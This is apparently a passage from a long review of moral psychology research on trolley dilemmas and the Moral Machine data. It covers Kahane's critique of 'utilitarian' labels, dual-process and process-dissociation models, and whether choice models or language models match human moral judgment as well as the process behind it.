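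Most of the evidence concerns the sixth step. Most participants accept the sacrifice in some dilemmas and reject it in others, which makes sense if they are weighing a rule against other considerations but not if they have discarded it. Those who accept sacrifices are no more willing than others to break rules against lying. Their answers also depend on whether the people involved are compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers, and whether they themselves would be among the survivors. Many say only that the sacrifice is permissible, whereas a utilitarian would say that it is required. Kahane also predicts, surely correctly but without citing an experiment, that hardly anyone would kill fifty people to save fifty-one.

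The usual trolley cases can't settle how people reason, because different ways of reasoning can lead to the same choice. Suppose one person counts only lives, and so accepts killing one to save n whenever n − 1 is more than 0. Another treats the rule against killing as worth three lives, and accepts only when n − 1 is more than 3. Both accept the sacrifice when n is 5, as would an egoist who expected to be among the five. The first two would disagree if n were 2, 3 or 4, but a researcher who always asks about five people won't see that difference.

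Kahane's account also changes what a model would need to replicate. Seeing that five is more than one takes no effort, so Kahane argues that people who think hard before accepting a sacrifice are probably weighing duties against each other. Kim and colleagues' formula, which adds up weighted considerations, looks more like this than like the application of a single principle. But the formula assumes that the weights are fixed, while Kahane leaves open whether people weigh moral rules differently in each context. Agrawal and colleagues had to add many exceptions to a similar formula before it predicted well, which is some evidence that the weights do vary with context.

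One reply is that the label "utilitarian" was only ever meant to describe the answer. The psychologist Paul Conway argues in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that a house is still a house whatever someone's reason for choosing it, and that a choice can likewise be consistent with utilitarianism even when the motive is not noble. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it means that two people, or a person and a model, can make "utilitarian" choices for entirely different reasons, so the label describes only a match in output.

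### Willingness to harm and concern for everyone

If Kahane is right about what sacrificial choices involve, those choices should be a poor measure of how much someone cares about people in general. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), Kahane and four co-authors ran several tests of this, comparing people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas with other signs of concern for everyone's well-being, such as willingness to give money to people in poor countries and identification with humanity as a whole. They consistently found either no relationship or a negative one.

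Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) turned this result into a two-dimensional model in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*. One dimension is instrumental harm, a willingness to harm some people to benefit a greater number. The other is impartial beneficence, a concern for everyone's well-being that gives no priority to oneself, one's family or one's country. Utilitarian theory demands both. To find out whether ordinary people who lean towards one also lean towards the other, the researchers developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that scores each separately.

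In the general population, scores for impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were independent. People with more empathic concern, a stronger identification with humanity and more concern for future generations scored higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm. People with more psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm, and more religious people scored higher on impartial beneficence. Among moral philosophers, the two scores were closely associated. Willingness to push the man off the footbridge is therefore some guide to a person's views on charity only if that person is a moral philosopher.

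Sacrificial dilemmas measure only part of the first dimension, since utilitarians also reject strict rules about honesty and promises. They don't measure the second dimension, which covers much of what people morally ought to do. Kahane and colleagues use British figures to show how demanding it is. The median gift to charity is £168 a year, but many members of the effective altruism movement pledge to give a tenth of their salary, which would be about £2,700 at the median. A visitor to the Moral Machine gives up nothing by clicking on a picture. A model could predict all of someone's sacrificial choices without providing any basis for predicting how much that person would give to strangers.

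Psychologists still disagree about how much sacrificial choices reveal about moral thinking. Conway and colleagues reported in 2018 that these choices partly reflect concern for others. They used a statistical method called process dissociation, which separates how strongly a person objects to causing harm from how much weight the person gives to outcomes. Kahane and colleagues accept that the method is an advance but deny that it measures impartiality. They argue that someone who prefers saving five strangers to saving one has made no personal sacrifice and has not put a stranger ahead of a friend.

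### Choices the Moral Machine leaves out

The Moral Machine's most important limit is that visitors must favour one group over the other. Bigman and Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat those involved equally. Roets, Bostyn and colleagues (2020) write in *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality* that this work suggests people often prefer equal treatment when they can choose it.

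Forced choices can hide such a preference. Suppose 80 out of 100 visitors think a car should ignore whether pedestrians are men or women, and the other 20 would save the women. If the 80 have to choose and pick at random, about 40 of them will save the women, making 60 in all. A logistic model fitted to these choices will give women a weight of ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, and it will predict the forced choices as well as any model could. But reading that weight as a mild preference for women shared by the population would be wrong about every visitor, because 80 want the car to ignore gender and the other 20 have more than a mild preference.

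Roets and colleagues' own experiments show how popular equality can be. They grouped people by which of two paintings they preferred, then asked them to allocate bonus points or penalties to pairs of other people. In a typical case, the options were 4 points each, 6 for one person and 4 for the other, or 7 and 2. Participants chose the equal split 75% of the time in one sample and 71% in another, and the split with the highest total 16% and 20% of the time. In a second study, the equal split gave both recipients less than the alternative did, for example 2 points each instead of 6 and 4. Participants still chose the equal split about half the time.

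The preference for the equal option was weaker for harm. When participants in the second study handed out penalties, they chose the option with the best total 58% and 55% of the time in the two samples, compared with 25% for bonuses. Moral Machine cases are all about harm, so a preference for saving more lives might well persist if an equal option were added. Preferences based on a pedestrian's sex or job would probably weaken more, because ignoring those traits causes no additional deaths.

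Every outcome on the site is also certain. The pictures show exactly who will die, whereas a driver on a real road has to guess. If swerving would certainly kill one person, and staying in lane had a 10% chance of killing five, the expected number of deaths would be 1 for swerving and 0.5 for staying. A model trained on the site's data is given no examples of how people handle such a risk. Körner and Deutsch repeat a more general worry that people develop their moral intuitions in a world of uncertain consequences and may apply them badly to stories in which the consequences are certain.

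Visitors can also see who is a doctor, an executive or a criminal, which a driver could not tell. The fitted weights therefore measure how people use such information once they have it, not whether they would look for it or think it right for a car to use it.

Finally, the visitors chose to take part. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that the visitors were not a representative sample, and most of those who gave their details were young men who had been to college. Researchers can reweight the answers to correct for age, sex and education, but not for whatever made someone want to visit the site.

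### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people's hypothetical answers are a good guide to what they would do. Students came one at a time into a laboratory where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in twenty seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine delivered no shock either way, as the students learned afterwards.

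Of the 192 students who faced this decision, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation, and 66% of them said they would press it. So people were more willing to make the sacrifice when it seemed real, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017).

All the students had also rated ten ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. Those who faced the mice had done so one or two weeks beforehand. Approval of sacrifice in these dilemmas predicted what students said they would do in the hypothetical mouse case, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relationship. For the real decision, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Students who approved more of sacrifice did report less doubt and discomfort about the real decision and, if they pressed the button, pressed it sooner.

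The main finding, that hypothetical answers don't predict behaviour, is weaker than it looks, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ. Two other researchers, Evans and Brandt, tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, but reply that the study had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

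The students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal separately. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, reanalysed the data by subtracting one rating from the other. This score came closer to predicting the real decision (odds ratio 1.56, p = 0.077), and by their calculation the data no longer favoured the conclusion that there was no relationship. Bostyn and Roets object that the subtraction discards information and assumes that the two ratings vary equally, which they do not. Neither side has enough data to rule out a weak relationship.

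Participants also had doubts about what they were told. On average, they were 55% sure that no shock would follow, although most still felt very uncomfortable. Experiments with other real stakes have given partly different results. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford cite their earlier experiments, in which participants could divert a loss of donated meals from five orphans to one. Bostyn and Roets reply that the orphans were far away and gained meals from the experiment whatever the participants chose, which may explain some of the difference. If they are right, people's choices when the stakes are real depend partly on the kind of harm.

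### Shocks to people

In a later experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypotheticals*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024) presented 438 participants with three people wired to receive a real electric shock that was painful but safe. If the participant did nothing, two of them would be shocked. The participant could instead redirect the shock to the third, in one version by walking up to that person and pressing a button on their shoulder, and in another from a distance.

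In the larger study, people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict what they did, which contradicts the strong reading of the mouse experiment. But Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay about the study, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. So even a model that perfectly predicted someone's hypothetical answers would be only a rough guide to that person's conduct.

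Whether participants acted up close or from a distance made no difference to what they chose. This is surprising, because Awad and colleagues attributed the footbridge gap partly to personal force. Personal force may matter less when people act than when they read about acting. Pressing a button on someone's shoulder may also be too mild to compare with pushing a man to his death.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again, and 35% of them switched. Bostyn reports that a person's first decision gave no information about the second, even though 65% repeated their choice. This can happen when most people favor the same option. If 77% choose it in each round, and each person's second choice is unrelated to the first, then 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% will switch.

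Some participants who switched wanted to share out the pain. One reported deliberately doing the opposite of what they had done before. Others thought that two people would suffer less because they had each other, or that fate had decided who sat where and participants should not interfere. Standard choice models leave out most of these considerations because they treat each decision separately and describe it by who would be harmed. The Moral Machine's cases are also unrelated, so visitors have no earlier victims to make up for.

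### Dilemmas as illusions

Defenders of trolley problems think much of this criticism misses the point. Cushman and Greene (2012), in *How moral dilemmas illuminate cognitive structure*, argue that some moral questions still divide people after generations of debate, and even seem to divide a single mind, because separate mental processes respond to the same case and produce conflicting conclusions. A dilemma is then useful to scientists because it shows where one process ends and another begins, just as a visual illusion can reveal how sight works.

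Plunkett and Greene argue that criticising trolley problems for failing to predict conduct is like criticising the Müller-Lyer illusion for failing to predict visual acuity. In the illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, and the second looks longer. People rarely come across such figures, and their susceptibility to them predicts little about how well they see. Plunkett and Greene are interested in why the same person approves of throwing the switch but disapproves of pushing the man, although the same number of people live and die in each case. Something in the mind must account for the difference. If everyone gave this same pair of answers, the answers could not predict any differences between people, but the contrast would still need explaining.

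Plunkett and Greene believe the dual-process account explains why people judge the push more harshly than the switch. They say people weigh costs and benefits in both cases, but the push also provokes an emotional response strong enough to make most of them disapprove. They also think answers to dilemmas are indirect evidence about real life, because psychopaths and patients with certain brain injuries, who have moral difficulties outside the laboratory, answer differently from other people.

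Hypothetical answers are worth studying for other reasons. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, note that few people ever face a trolley-like decision, but everyone judges those who do. Someone's opinion of a general who bombs a target near a school is a real moral judgment, even if that person will never command an army. Bostyn and Roets agree that dilemmas can be valuable without predicting behaviour. They object only to the idea that psychologists should stop studying differences between people, or between what people say and what they do.

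The comparison with illusions is a fairly good reply to the complaints about realism and conduct. It is a weaker reply to Kahane, since an experimenter can find a real contrast between two cases and still misdescribe what people are thinking in each. The comparison also depends on how the experimenter uses the dilemma. Researchers learn about vision from the Müller-Lyer figure by changing the arrowheads, limiting viewing time or testing people with particular impairments, and then comparing the results. They would learn much less from a single list of judged lengths.

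A model trained only on people's answers can reproduce their judgments without explaining them. Suppose that in the Müller-Lyer illusion, people judge the line with reversed arrowheads to be 10% longer than it is. A formula that multiplied the length of every such line by 1.1 would predict their judgments very well, but it would not explain why the line looks longer. Similarly, a choice model with a penalty for pushing would reproduce people's greater reluctance to push a man off a footbridge than to divert the trolley with a switch, whether that reluctance comes from an emotional response, a rule about using people or a doubt that the man's body would stop the trolley.

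The defence gives critics of the training data another argument. Illusions are useful because they are unusual cases, in which processes that normally give the same result give different ones. Nobody would train a general model of human sight on illusions alone, and if sacrificial dilemmas are the moral equivalent, forty million answers to them are an equally unrepresentative sample of moral judgment.

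## Whether choices can reveal the process: the dual-process dispute

Greene defends trolley dilemmas as a tool for finding out which mental processes produce moral judgments. Psychologists have used them this way since 2001 and still disagree about what the processes are. Their dispute matters for choice models because it shows how much people's verdicts can reveal about how they reached them. The psychologists could also distract participants, hurry them and scan their brains, while a choice model is usually trained only on the answers.

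### Greene's account and the brain scans

In Greene's dual-process account, most people object to pushing the man off the footbridge because of a fast, automatic emotional response. Comparing five deaths with one is slower and takes attention and effort. This comparison usually decides the switch case, which provokes much less emotion. Greene therefore attributes refusals mainly to emotion and sacrificial choices mainly to controlled reasoning.

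*An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene and colleagues, 2001) tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain. In each of two experiments, nine people in a scanner judged whether the proposed action in each of 60 dilemmas was appropriate. Some dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. The researchers classed a moral dilemma as personal if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and would do more than deflect an existing threat. By this definition, pushing the man off the footbridge and taking one person's organs to save five others are personal. Diverting the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet are impersonal.

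In both experiments, personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion. In the second experiment, people also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to disapprove of one. The researchers had predicted this by analogy with the Stroop task, in which people are slow to say "green" when the word "red" appears in green ink, because they have to overcome an automatic response.

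The difference in response times turned out to be an artefact. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that several of the personal dilemmas proposed a harm for no good reason, which people quickly rejected. Suppose refusals take three seconds in these easy dilemmas and six in hard ones, where there is a real conflict, and refusals are split evenly between the two. The average refusal takes 4.5 seconds. Approvals occur only in the hard dilemmas and take six seconds, so they look slower even though both answers take equally long in those dilemmas. Greene (2009) accepted in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that the original response times did not support the theory.

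Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the scans compared kinds of dilemma, not kinds of answer, so they could not show that approval and refusal came from different processes. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004) did compare answers. In difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to kill a crying baby to save a group of townspeople, part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people approved of the harm. Greene's team associated this area with abstract reasoning and control. But activity in the posterior cingulate, which the 2001 paper had linked to emotion, also predicted approval. The team acknowledged that this challenged an overly simple division between cognition and emotion.

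We can infer a mental process from an active brain area only if the area is fairly specific to that process. Quinlan and Cohen object that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also takes part in working memory and decision-making generally. Its activity is therefore weak evidence that people were calculating the greater good.

Greene also cites patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion. In a 2007 study, six such patients approved of harm in hard personal dilemmas about five times as often as the comparison group, as one would expect if an emotional response normally holds people back. Critics replied that the damage included an area the theory had held responsible for controlled reasoning, so the patients should have approved less often. Greene answered that the patients no longer had an emotional response to override.

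### What distraction changed

A scan shows which areas are active during a judgment, but not whether they cause it. In 2008, Greene and colleagues therefore tried to interfere with controlled reasoning. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* describes how participants judged dilemmas while watching a stream of numerals and responding to every 5. If sacrificial choices depend on controlled reasoning, distracted people should make them more slowly or less often.

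Participants under cognitive load took about 0.75 seconds longer to make sacrificial choices, according to *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (Zheng, Wang and Tian, 2025), while the time they took to refuse did not change significantly. The share of sacrificial choices did not change significantly either. This difference in timing was the best early evidence that people reach the two answers in different ways, but a choice model fitted to the verdicts alone would have found almost nothing to distinguish the load condition from the control.

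### One sum or two processes

Greene concedes that a single system could in principle do what both processes do, by giving weights to the features that make a harm personal and to a principle of saving more lives. Kim and colleagues' logistic model has this form. The 42-country survey illustrates how easily a single system and a dual-process one can produce the same endorsement rates. In the survey, 81% of respondents endorsed the sacrifice at the switch and 51% endorsed it on the footbridge. A weighted sum gives these rates if the sacrifice has a utility of ln(0.81/0.19) = 1.45 at the switch and ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 on the footbridge, so it needs a penalty of 1.41 for the push.

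A crude two-process model assumes that the push sets off an alarm in 37% of people, who refuse however many lives pushing would save. Everyone else answers as they would at the switch. The model predicts that 0.63 × 0.81 = 51% of people will endorse the push, so it fits the survey as well as the weighted sum does.

Another pair of cases could separate the two models. Suppose the trolley threatens many more people, and 95% endorse the sacrifice at the switch, which corresponds to a utility of 2.94. On the footbridge, the weighted sum predicts that 1/(1 + e^−(2.94 − 1.41)) = 82% will endorse it, and the alarm model predicts 0.63 × 0.95 = 60%. Choices can therefore be evidence against a process if the researcher picks cases where the rival processes predict different choices. A defender of the alarm model could still say that the alarm weakens as the number of lives grows, and testing that version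 would require more cases.

### Values attached to actions or to outcomes

In 2013, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed a version of the dual-process account that drew on research into how people and animals learn from rewards. In this account, one system values an action by how it has turned out in the past, while the other models the present situation and values an action by its likely consequences. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) summarises and extends the idea.

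The standard formula for action-based value is

Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old),

where Q is the value of the action, r is the latest reward or punishment, and α sets how fast the value changes. Suppose that pushing people starts with a value of 0 for a child, that α is 0.2, and that every push earns a punishment worth −10. After one push the value is −2, after two it is −3.6, and after three it is −4.88. The child now has a negative value for pushing that contains no information about why pushing was bad.

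Outcome-based value is a sum over the possible consequences,

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) v(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and v(o) is how good or bad that outcome is. If pushing someone would save five lives, this value can be positive while the learned value of pushing stays negative.

This version explains the footbridge gap without treating one process as emotional and the other as rational. Most people learned early in life that shoving others has bad consequences, but few have any experience with railway switches. To isolate action-based value, Cushman and colleagues asked people about acts that are typically harmful but could not hurt anyone in the case at hand, such as shooting a prop gun. Someone who still dislikes the idea is probably responding to the act rather than its expected results.

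The footbridge case alone cannot separate the two systems in this way, because pushing the man always kills him. If a choice model assigns a negative weight to pushing, the weight might reflect a learned dislike of the act, a judgment about its consequences, or both.

### Sacrificial answers that come first

Greene's account is often taken to mean that people first feel that the harm is wrong, and some then reason their way to accepting it. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this in 2019 by asking for two answers to each dilemma. Participants gave the first immediately, with a deadline and a memory task to prevent deliberation, and the second with no time limit. Most of those who chose the sacrifice in their second answer had also chosen it in their first, so they had not needed deliberation to correct an intuitive refusal.

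People who refuse also seem to notice the benefits of the sacrifice quickly. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) found that participants who rejected harm sensed the conflict even while a memory task kept them busy. The researchers concluded that intuition can favour both answers at once. Zheng and colleagues explain that in the resulting hybrid model, the stronger intuition determines the first answer, and people are more likely to change it when the two intuitions are close in strength.

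Experiments on distraction and time pressure have given mixed results. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) found that people made sacrificial choices in 48.6% of dilemmas under time pressure and 45.3% when they had to wait. This difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one Greene's account predicts. Distraction made no significant difference either. Across 68 published effects of such manipulations, involving 14,003 people, the average effect is in the direction Greene's account predicts but is not statistically significant.

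Zheng and colleagues even found the opposite effect. They asked 102 students to remember a pattern of dots while deciding whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Students given a harder pattern chose the sacrifice more often when they had to carry it out themselves. The difficulty of the pattern made no difference when they only had to let a friend carry it out. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that thinking about one's own responsibility for a harm takes effort and makes people more likely to refuse.

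If that explanation is right, deliberation can lead to either answer. *On the Wrong Track* (Kahane, 2012) had already argued against tying one type of process to one type of verdict. The hybrid model allows for this, but unless researchers measure the strength of the two intuitions beforehand, it is also compatible with almost any result, whether distraction raises the rate of sacrificial choices, lowers it or has no effect.

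Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay's reanalysis of response times challenges the sequence more precisely. People tend to be slow when they give an answer that is unusual for them or for the dilemma. To allow for this, Baron and Gürçay applied the logistic choice rule to t − d, where t is a person's tendency to choose the sacrifice and d is a dilemma's resistance to it. When t equals d, the two answers are equally likely, so neither is unusual. If sacrificial choices often came from correcting a first impulse, they should still take longer than refusals at this point, but they did not across 26 data sets.

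Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019), in *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*, also discuss conflict as an alternative to the corrective account. Conflict can explain a result that had puzzled Greene. In a follow-up analysis of the 2008 experiment, people who often chose the sacrifice were slower when they refused it, and people who rarely chose it were slower when they did. Kim and colleagues' finding that Moral Machine visitors took longer over close calls fits the same pattern.

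But conflict alone does not explain why distraction slowed only sacrificial choices in both of Greene's groups. The reanalysis is evidence against a strict sequence of impulse followed by correction, but it does not settle whether two processes run side by side.

### Equal choices from different inclinations

If two processes run side by side, a verdict reflects both. Patil and colleagues (2021) stress that the dual-process account treats them as independent, so a person can have a strong tendency towards both answers or neither. Someone may accept a sacrifice because they reason carefully about outcomes or because harming people does not trouble them much. For this reason, Conway calls it "an error to equate judgments with processes" in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*.

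*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) adapts process dissociation, a method from memory research, to separate concern for outcomes from aversion to causing harm. The method compares sacrificial dilemmas with matched cases in which the harm brings no greater benefit. In one dilemma, reproduced in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020), a mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and you can avoid them only by hitting an old woman. In the matched case, you can avoid them only by hitting a group of children. Concern for outcomes favours swerving in the first version and opposes it in the second, while an aversion to causing harm opposes it in both.

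Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes determines the answer, and let D be the probability that an aversion to harm determines it when concern for outcomes does not. The model assumes that a person with neither inclination accepts the harm. Then

P(reject | no benefit) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject | sacrificial) = (1 − U)D.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

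Suppose that groups A and B both reject harm in 50% of sacrificial dilemmas. When the harm brings no greater benefit, group A rejects it 80% of the time and group B 60%. For group A, U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and D = 0.50/0.70 ≈ 0.71. For group B, U = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 and D = 0.50/0.90 ≈ 0.56. Group A has stronger inclinations of both kinds, but they offset each other in the sacrificial dilemmas. A choice model trained only on those dilemmas would learn the same 50% rejection rate for both groups and could not distinguish them, however much data it had.

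The extra cases separate the groups but don't show why they differ. The equations assume that concern for outcomes determines the choice whenever it conflicts with an aversion to harm. If the aversion determines the choice instead, the sacrificial equation becomes P(reject) = D, and the no-benefit equation stays the same. Both groups then have D = 0.50 and differ only in their concern for outcomes.

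Mistakes could also produce the difference. Quinlan and Cohen object that process dissociation assumes that people who try to choose the better outcome always succeed. Suppose group B has the same inclinations as group A but gives the opposite of its intended answer a third of the time. It would reject 0.80 × 2/3 + 0.20 × 1/3 = 60% of the harms without a benefit and still reject 50% of the sacrifices. The table shows how to interpret the same four rejection rates under each assumption.

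| Assumption | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concern for outcomes wins conflicts | U = 0.30, D = 0.71 | U = 0.10, D = 0.56 |
| Aversion to harm wins conflicts | U = 0.60, D = 0.50 | U = 0.20, D = 0.50 |
| Outcomes win, and group B errs a third of the time | U = 0.30, D = 0.71 | U = 0.30, D = 0.71 |

An error rate of one in three is implausibly high for people who are paying attention, but smaller differences in how carefully people answer would still distort the estimates. Experiments can help to choose between the other two rows. Conway and Gawronski found that distraction lowered U without affecting D, and that encouraging empathy raised D without affecting U. Suppose that distraction halves group A's U from 0.30 to 0.15 and leaves D at 0.71. The group would then reject 61% of sacrifices and 76% of harms without a benefit. Someone who assumed that aversion determines the choice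 when the two processes conflict would conclude that distraction had both lowered U and raised D from 0.50 to 0.61. Conway and Gawronski's finding that each manipulation changed only one parameter is therefore some evidence for their version of the equations.

Process dissociation has also shown patterns that verdicts alone would have hidden. People with more psychopathic traits make more sacrificial choices, which Conway traced to lower D rather than higher U. In three experiments, Ludwig and colleagues found that D was higher and U lower when the harm was a means to saving others or required personal force. They had expected using harm as a means to affect only D, and the share of refusals could not have shown that both had changed.

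It is less certain what U and D measure. Ludwig and colleagues accept that U mainly reflects concern for outcomes, but they cite evidence that D can reflect explicit moral principles as well as an emotional aversion to harm. Someone who refuses in horror and someone who refuses after recalling a rule might therefore both have a D of 0.71.

### Norms and a preference for doing nothing

A refusal may also reflect the preference for inaction that Körner and Deutsch pointed out. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) presents the CNI model, which was developed to separate this preference from moral objections. The model uses some cases in which a norm forbids the action and others in which a norm requires it. For example, a norm against killing forbids you to push the man off the footbridge, but may require you to stop somebody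 else from pushing him. The cases also vary in whether acting would do more good than harm, which gives four versions of each dilemma.

C is the probability that consequences determine the answer. If they do not, N is the probability that the norm does. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. Let r = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), the probability that a person acts for neither reason. The probabilities of acting are then:

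| | Acting does more harm than good | Acting does more good than harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The norm forbids acting | r | C + r |
| The norm requires acting | (1 − C)N + r | C + (1 − C)N + r |

In the top row, which corresponds to the cases that process dissociation uses, U equals C and D equals N + (1 − N)I, so D combines respect for norms with a preference for inaction. A person with an N of 0.5 and an I of 0.6 has a D of 0.8, the same as a person with no respect for norms and an I of 0.8.

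The model has changed the interpretation of some earlier results. Zheng and colleagues cite a CNI study in which distraction affected people's preference for inaction but not their sensitivity to consequences, whereas Conway and Gawronski had found that distraction lowered U. In a Minds Online discussion, one of the model's developers reported that people with psychopathy were less sensitive than others to both norms and consequences, and more willing to act regardless of either. Calling their sacrificial choices "utilitarian" would therefore be misleading.

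The same researcher acknowledged that the model cannot describe individuals, because each person answers too few dilemmas. This limits its use in testing for a process match, since moral judgments happen in individuals. Quinlan and Cohen add that the CNI model still assumes that only its three factors matter, that each factor always favours the answer the researchers assigned to it, and that nobody makes mistakes in applying it.

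Another problem is that the results depend on the assumed order of the factors. Suppose people act in 14%, 44%, 49% and 79% of cases, reading the table from left to right and top to bottom. The model gives C = 0.30, N = 0.50 and I = 0.60. If norms take priority over consequences instead, the same rates give C = 0.46, N = 0.35 and I = 0.60. The assumed order therefore determines whether people seem to care more about norms or consequences. Both versions fit these rates perfectly, as they would any rates that the original model fits, so collecting more answers to the same four kinds of case cannot decide between them.

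### Learning which way to decide

All these methods treat a person's inclinations as fixed during the experiment. Maier and colleagues studied how those inclinations change, in four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each person faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders, and learned how each decision turned out before facing the next. One option followed a moral rule, and the other was the one favored by weighing costs and benefits. For half the participants, the rule-based option always turned out badly and the cost-benefit option always turned out well, and for the other half it was the reverse.

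In the first experiment, the share of cost–benefit choices rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last among people for whom such choices succeeded, and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% among people for whom following rules succeeded. The average of the two groups rose only from 54% to 56%. A fixed choice model fitted to everyone's answers would therefore show hardly any change over the session, although the groups ended 24 points apart.

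Participants might have learned which decision strategy works better, or just whether it is better to act. The researchers varied whether the rule required action and compared computational models of both kinds of learning. In the second experiment, learning about decision strategies best explained the behavior of 89.4% of participants for whom cost–benefit choices succeeded, but only 27.9% of those for whom following rules succeeded. Most of the latter group's choices looked more like learning whether to act. Maier and colleagues suggest that cost–benefit reasoning is easier to learn about because it is a single strategy, whereas the relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next.

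Some of the learning carried over to other decisions. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between ordinary medical research and a charity that promotes deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development. People whose cost–benefit choices had succeeded gave the charity £97.70 on average, and the others gave it £86.73. That difference was barely significant, and a larger experiment with three donation decisions found no significant effect across all participants. But the effect was clear among those who had learned about ways of deciding, and it appeared again in a seemingly unrelated study about two hours later.

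The results also bear on Cushman's and Crockett's distinction. Participants changed their estimates of how likely each kind of choice was to turn out well, but not their feelings about harmless versions of violent acts. This suggests they learned about outcomes rather than attaching new values to actions. Maier and colleagues are cautious about this, because they did not design the experiments to separate these two kinds of learning, and participants may have adjusted their estimates to justify a feeling.

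About half of the participants followed the rule in the first dilemma, but at least 95% showed some sign of learning from consequences. So most of those who initially followed a rule were willing to rely on it less if it kept leading to bad results, which their first choices could not have shown. A modeller can let the weights change with experience, as Maier and colleagues did, but only if the data include how earlier choices turned out. The Moral Machine's data do not include this, because the site's outcomes are certain and visitors have nothing to learn from them.

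### No agreed process to match

Choices rule out some accounts of moral judgment. People who would throw the switch but not push the man cannot be counting only lives, whatever role emotion or deliberation plays. Experiments that use matched cases, distraction or feedback rule out more accounts. But each method requires assumptions about how the remaining processes combine, and psychologists who make different assumptions draw different conclusions from the same answers.

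Anyone who claims that a model shares the human process therefore has to say which account of that process they mean. Kim and colleagues' formula could match the human process if people reach moral judgments by adding up weighted considerations, but not if a separate, automatic signal can override the sum. A network with such a signal against pushing would be closer to Greene's account, but it might still differ from people if its signal came from a fixed rule and theirs came from the remembered results of past actions. The right account may also vary from person to person, since Maier and colleagues' participants did not all learn in the same way. A single model could then match the process of some people and only the verdicts of others.

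## Whether the match survives new wording, context and questions

Researchers can check whether a model's answers change when people's do, even if psychologists disagree about how people reach moral judgments. A model with a function match would change its answer whenever people change theirs, and by the same amount, but a model with only an output match might not.

An ordinary test compares the model's answer to a case with people's average answer. A test with altered cases also compares how much, and in what direction, each answer changes when the case is altered. The model can fail by ignoring an alteration that changes people's answers, or by responding to one that doesn't. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, and criticized existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully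 curated scenarios.

### A few changed words

The best-known test of this kind is Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues' *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They took 30 of the 464 scenarios on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated 0.95 with people's in 2023. For each they wrote a second version that kept most of the words but changed the meaning, sometimes by altering a single letter. In one pair, somebody cuts off an elder's beard to shame him in one version and to shave him in the other.

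In the final sample, 374 Americans each rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The researchers gave the same instructions, along with some example ratings, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, which is built on that Llama model. They averaged ten answers from each model.

People gave a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners an average rating of 2.60, and a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones −1.35. GPT-4o-mini gave both nearly the same rating, at 3.86 and 3.81. People disapproved of taking a shortcut to win a marathon (−2.51) but approved of running on the course to win it (1.22). GPT-4o-mini rated both negatively, at −3.80 and −3.90.

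| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | | | 2.20 |
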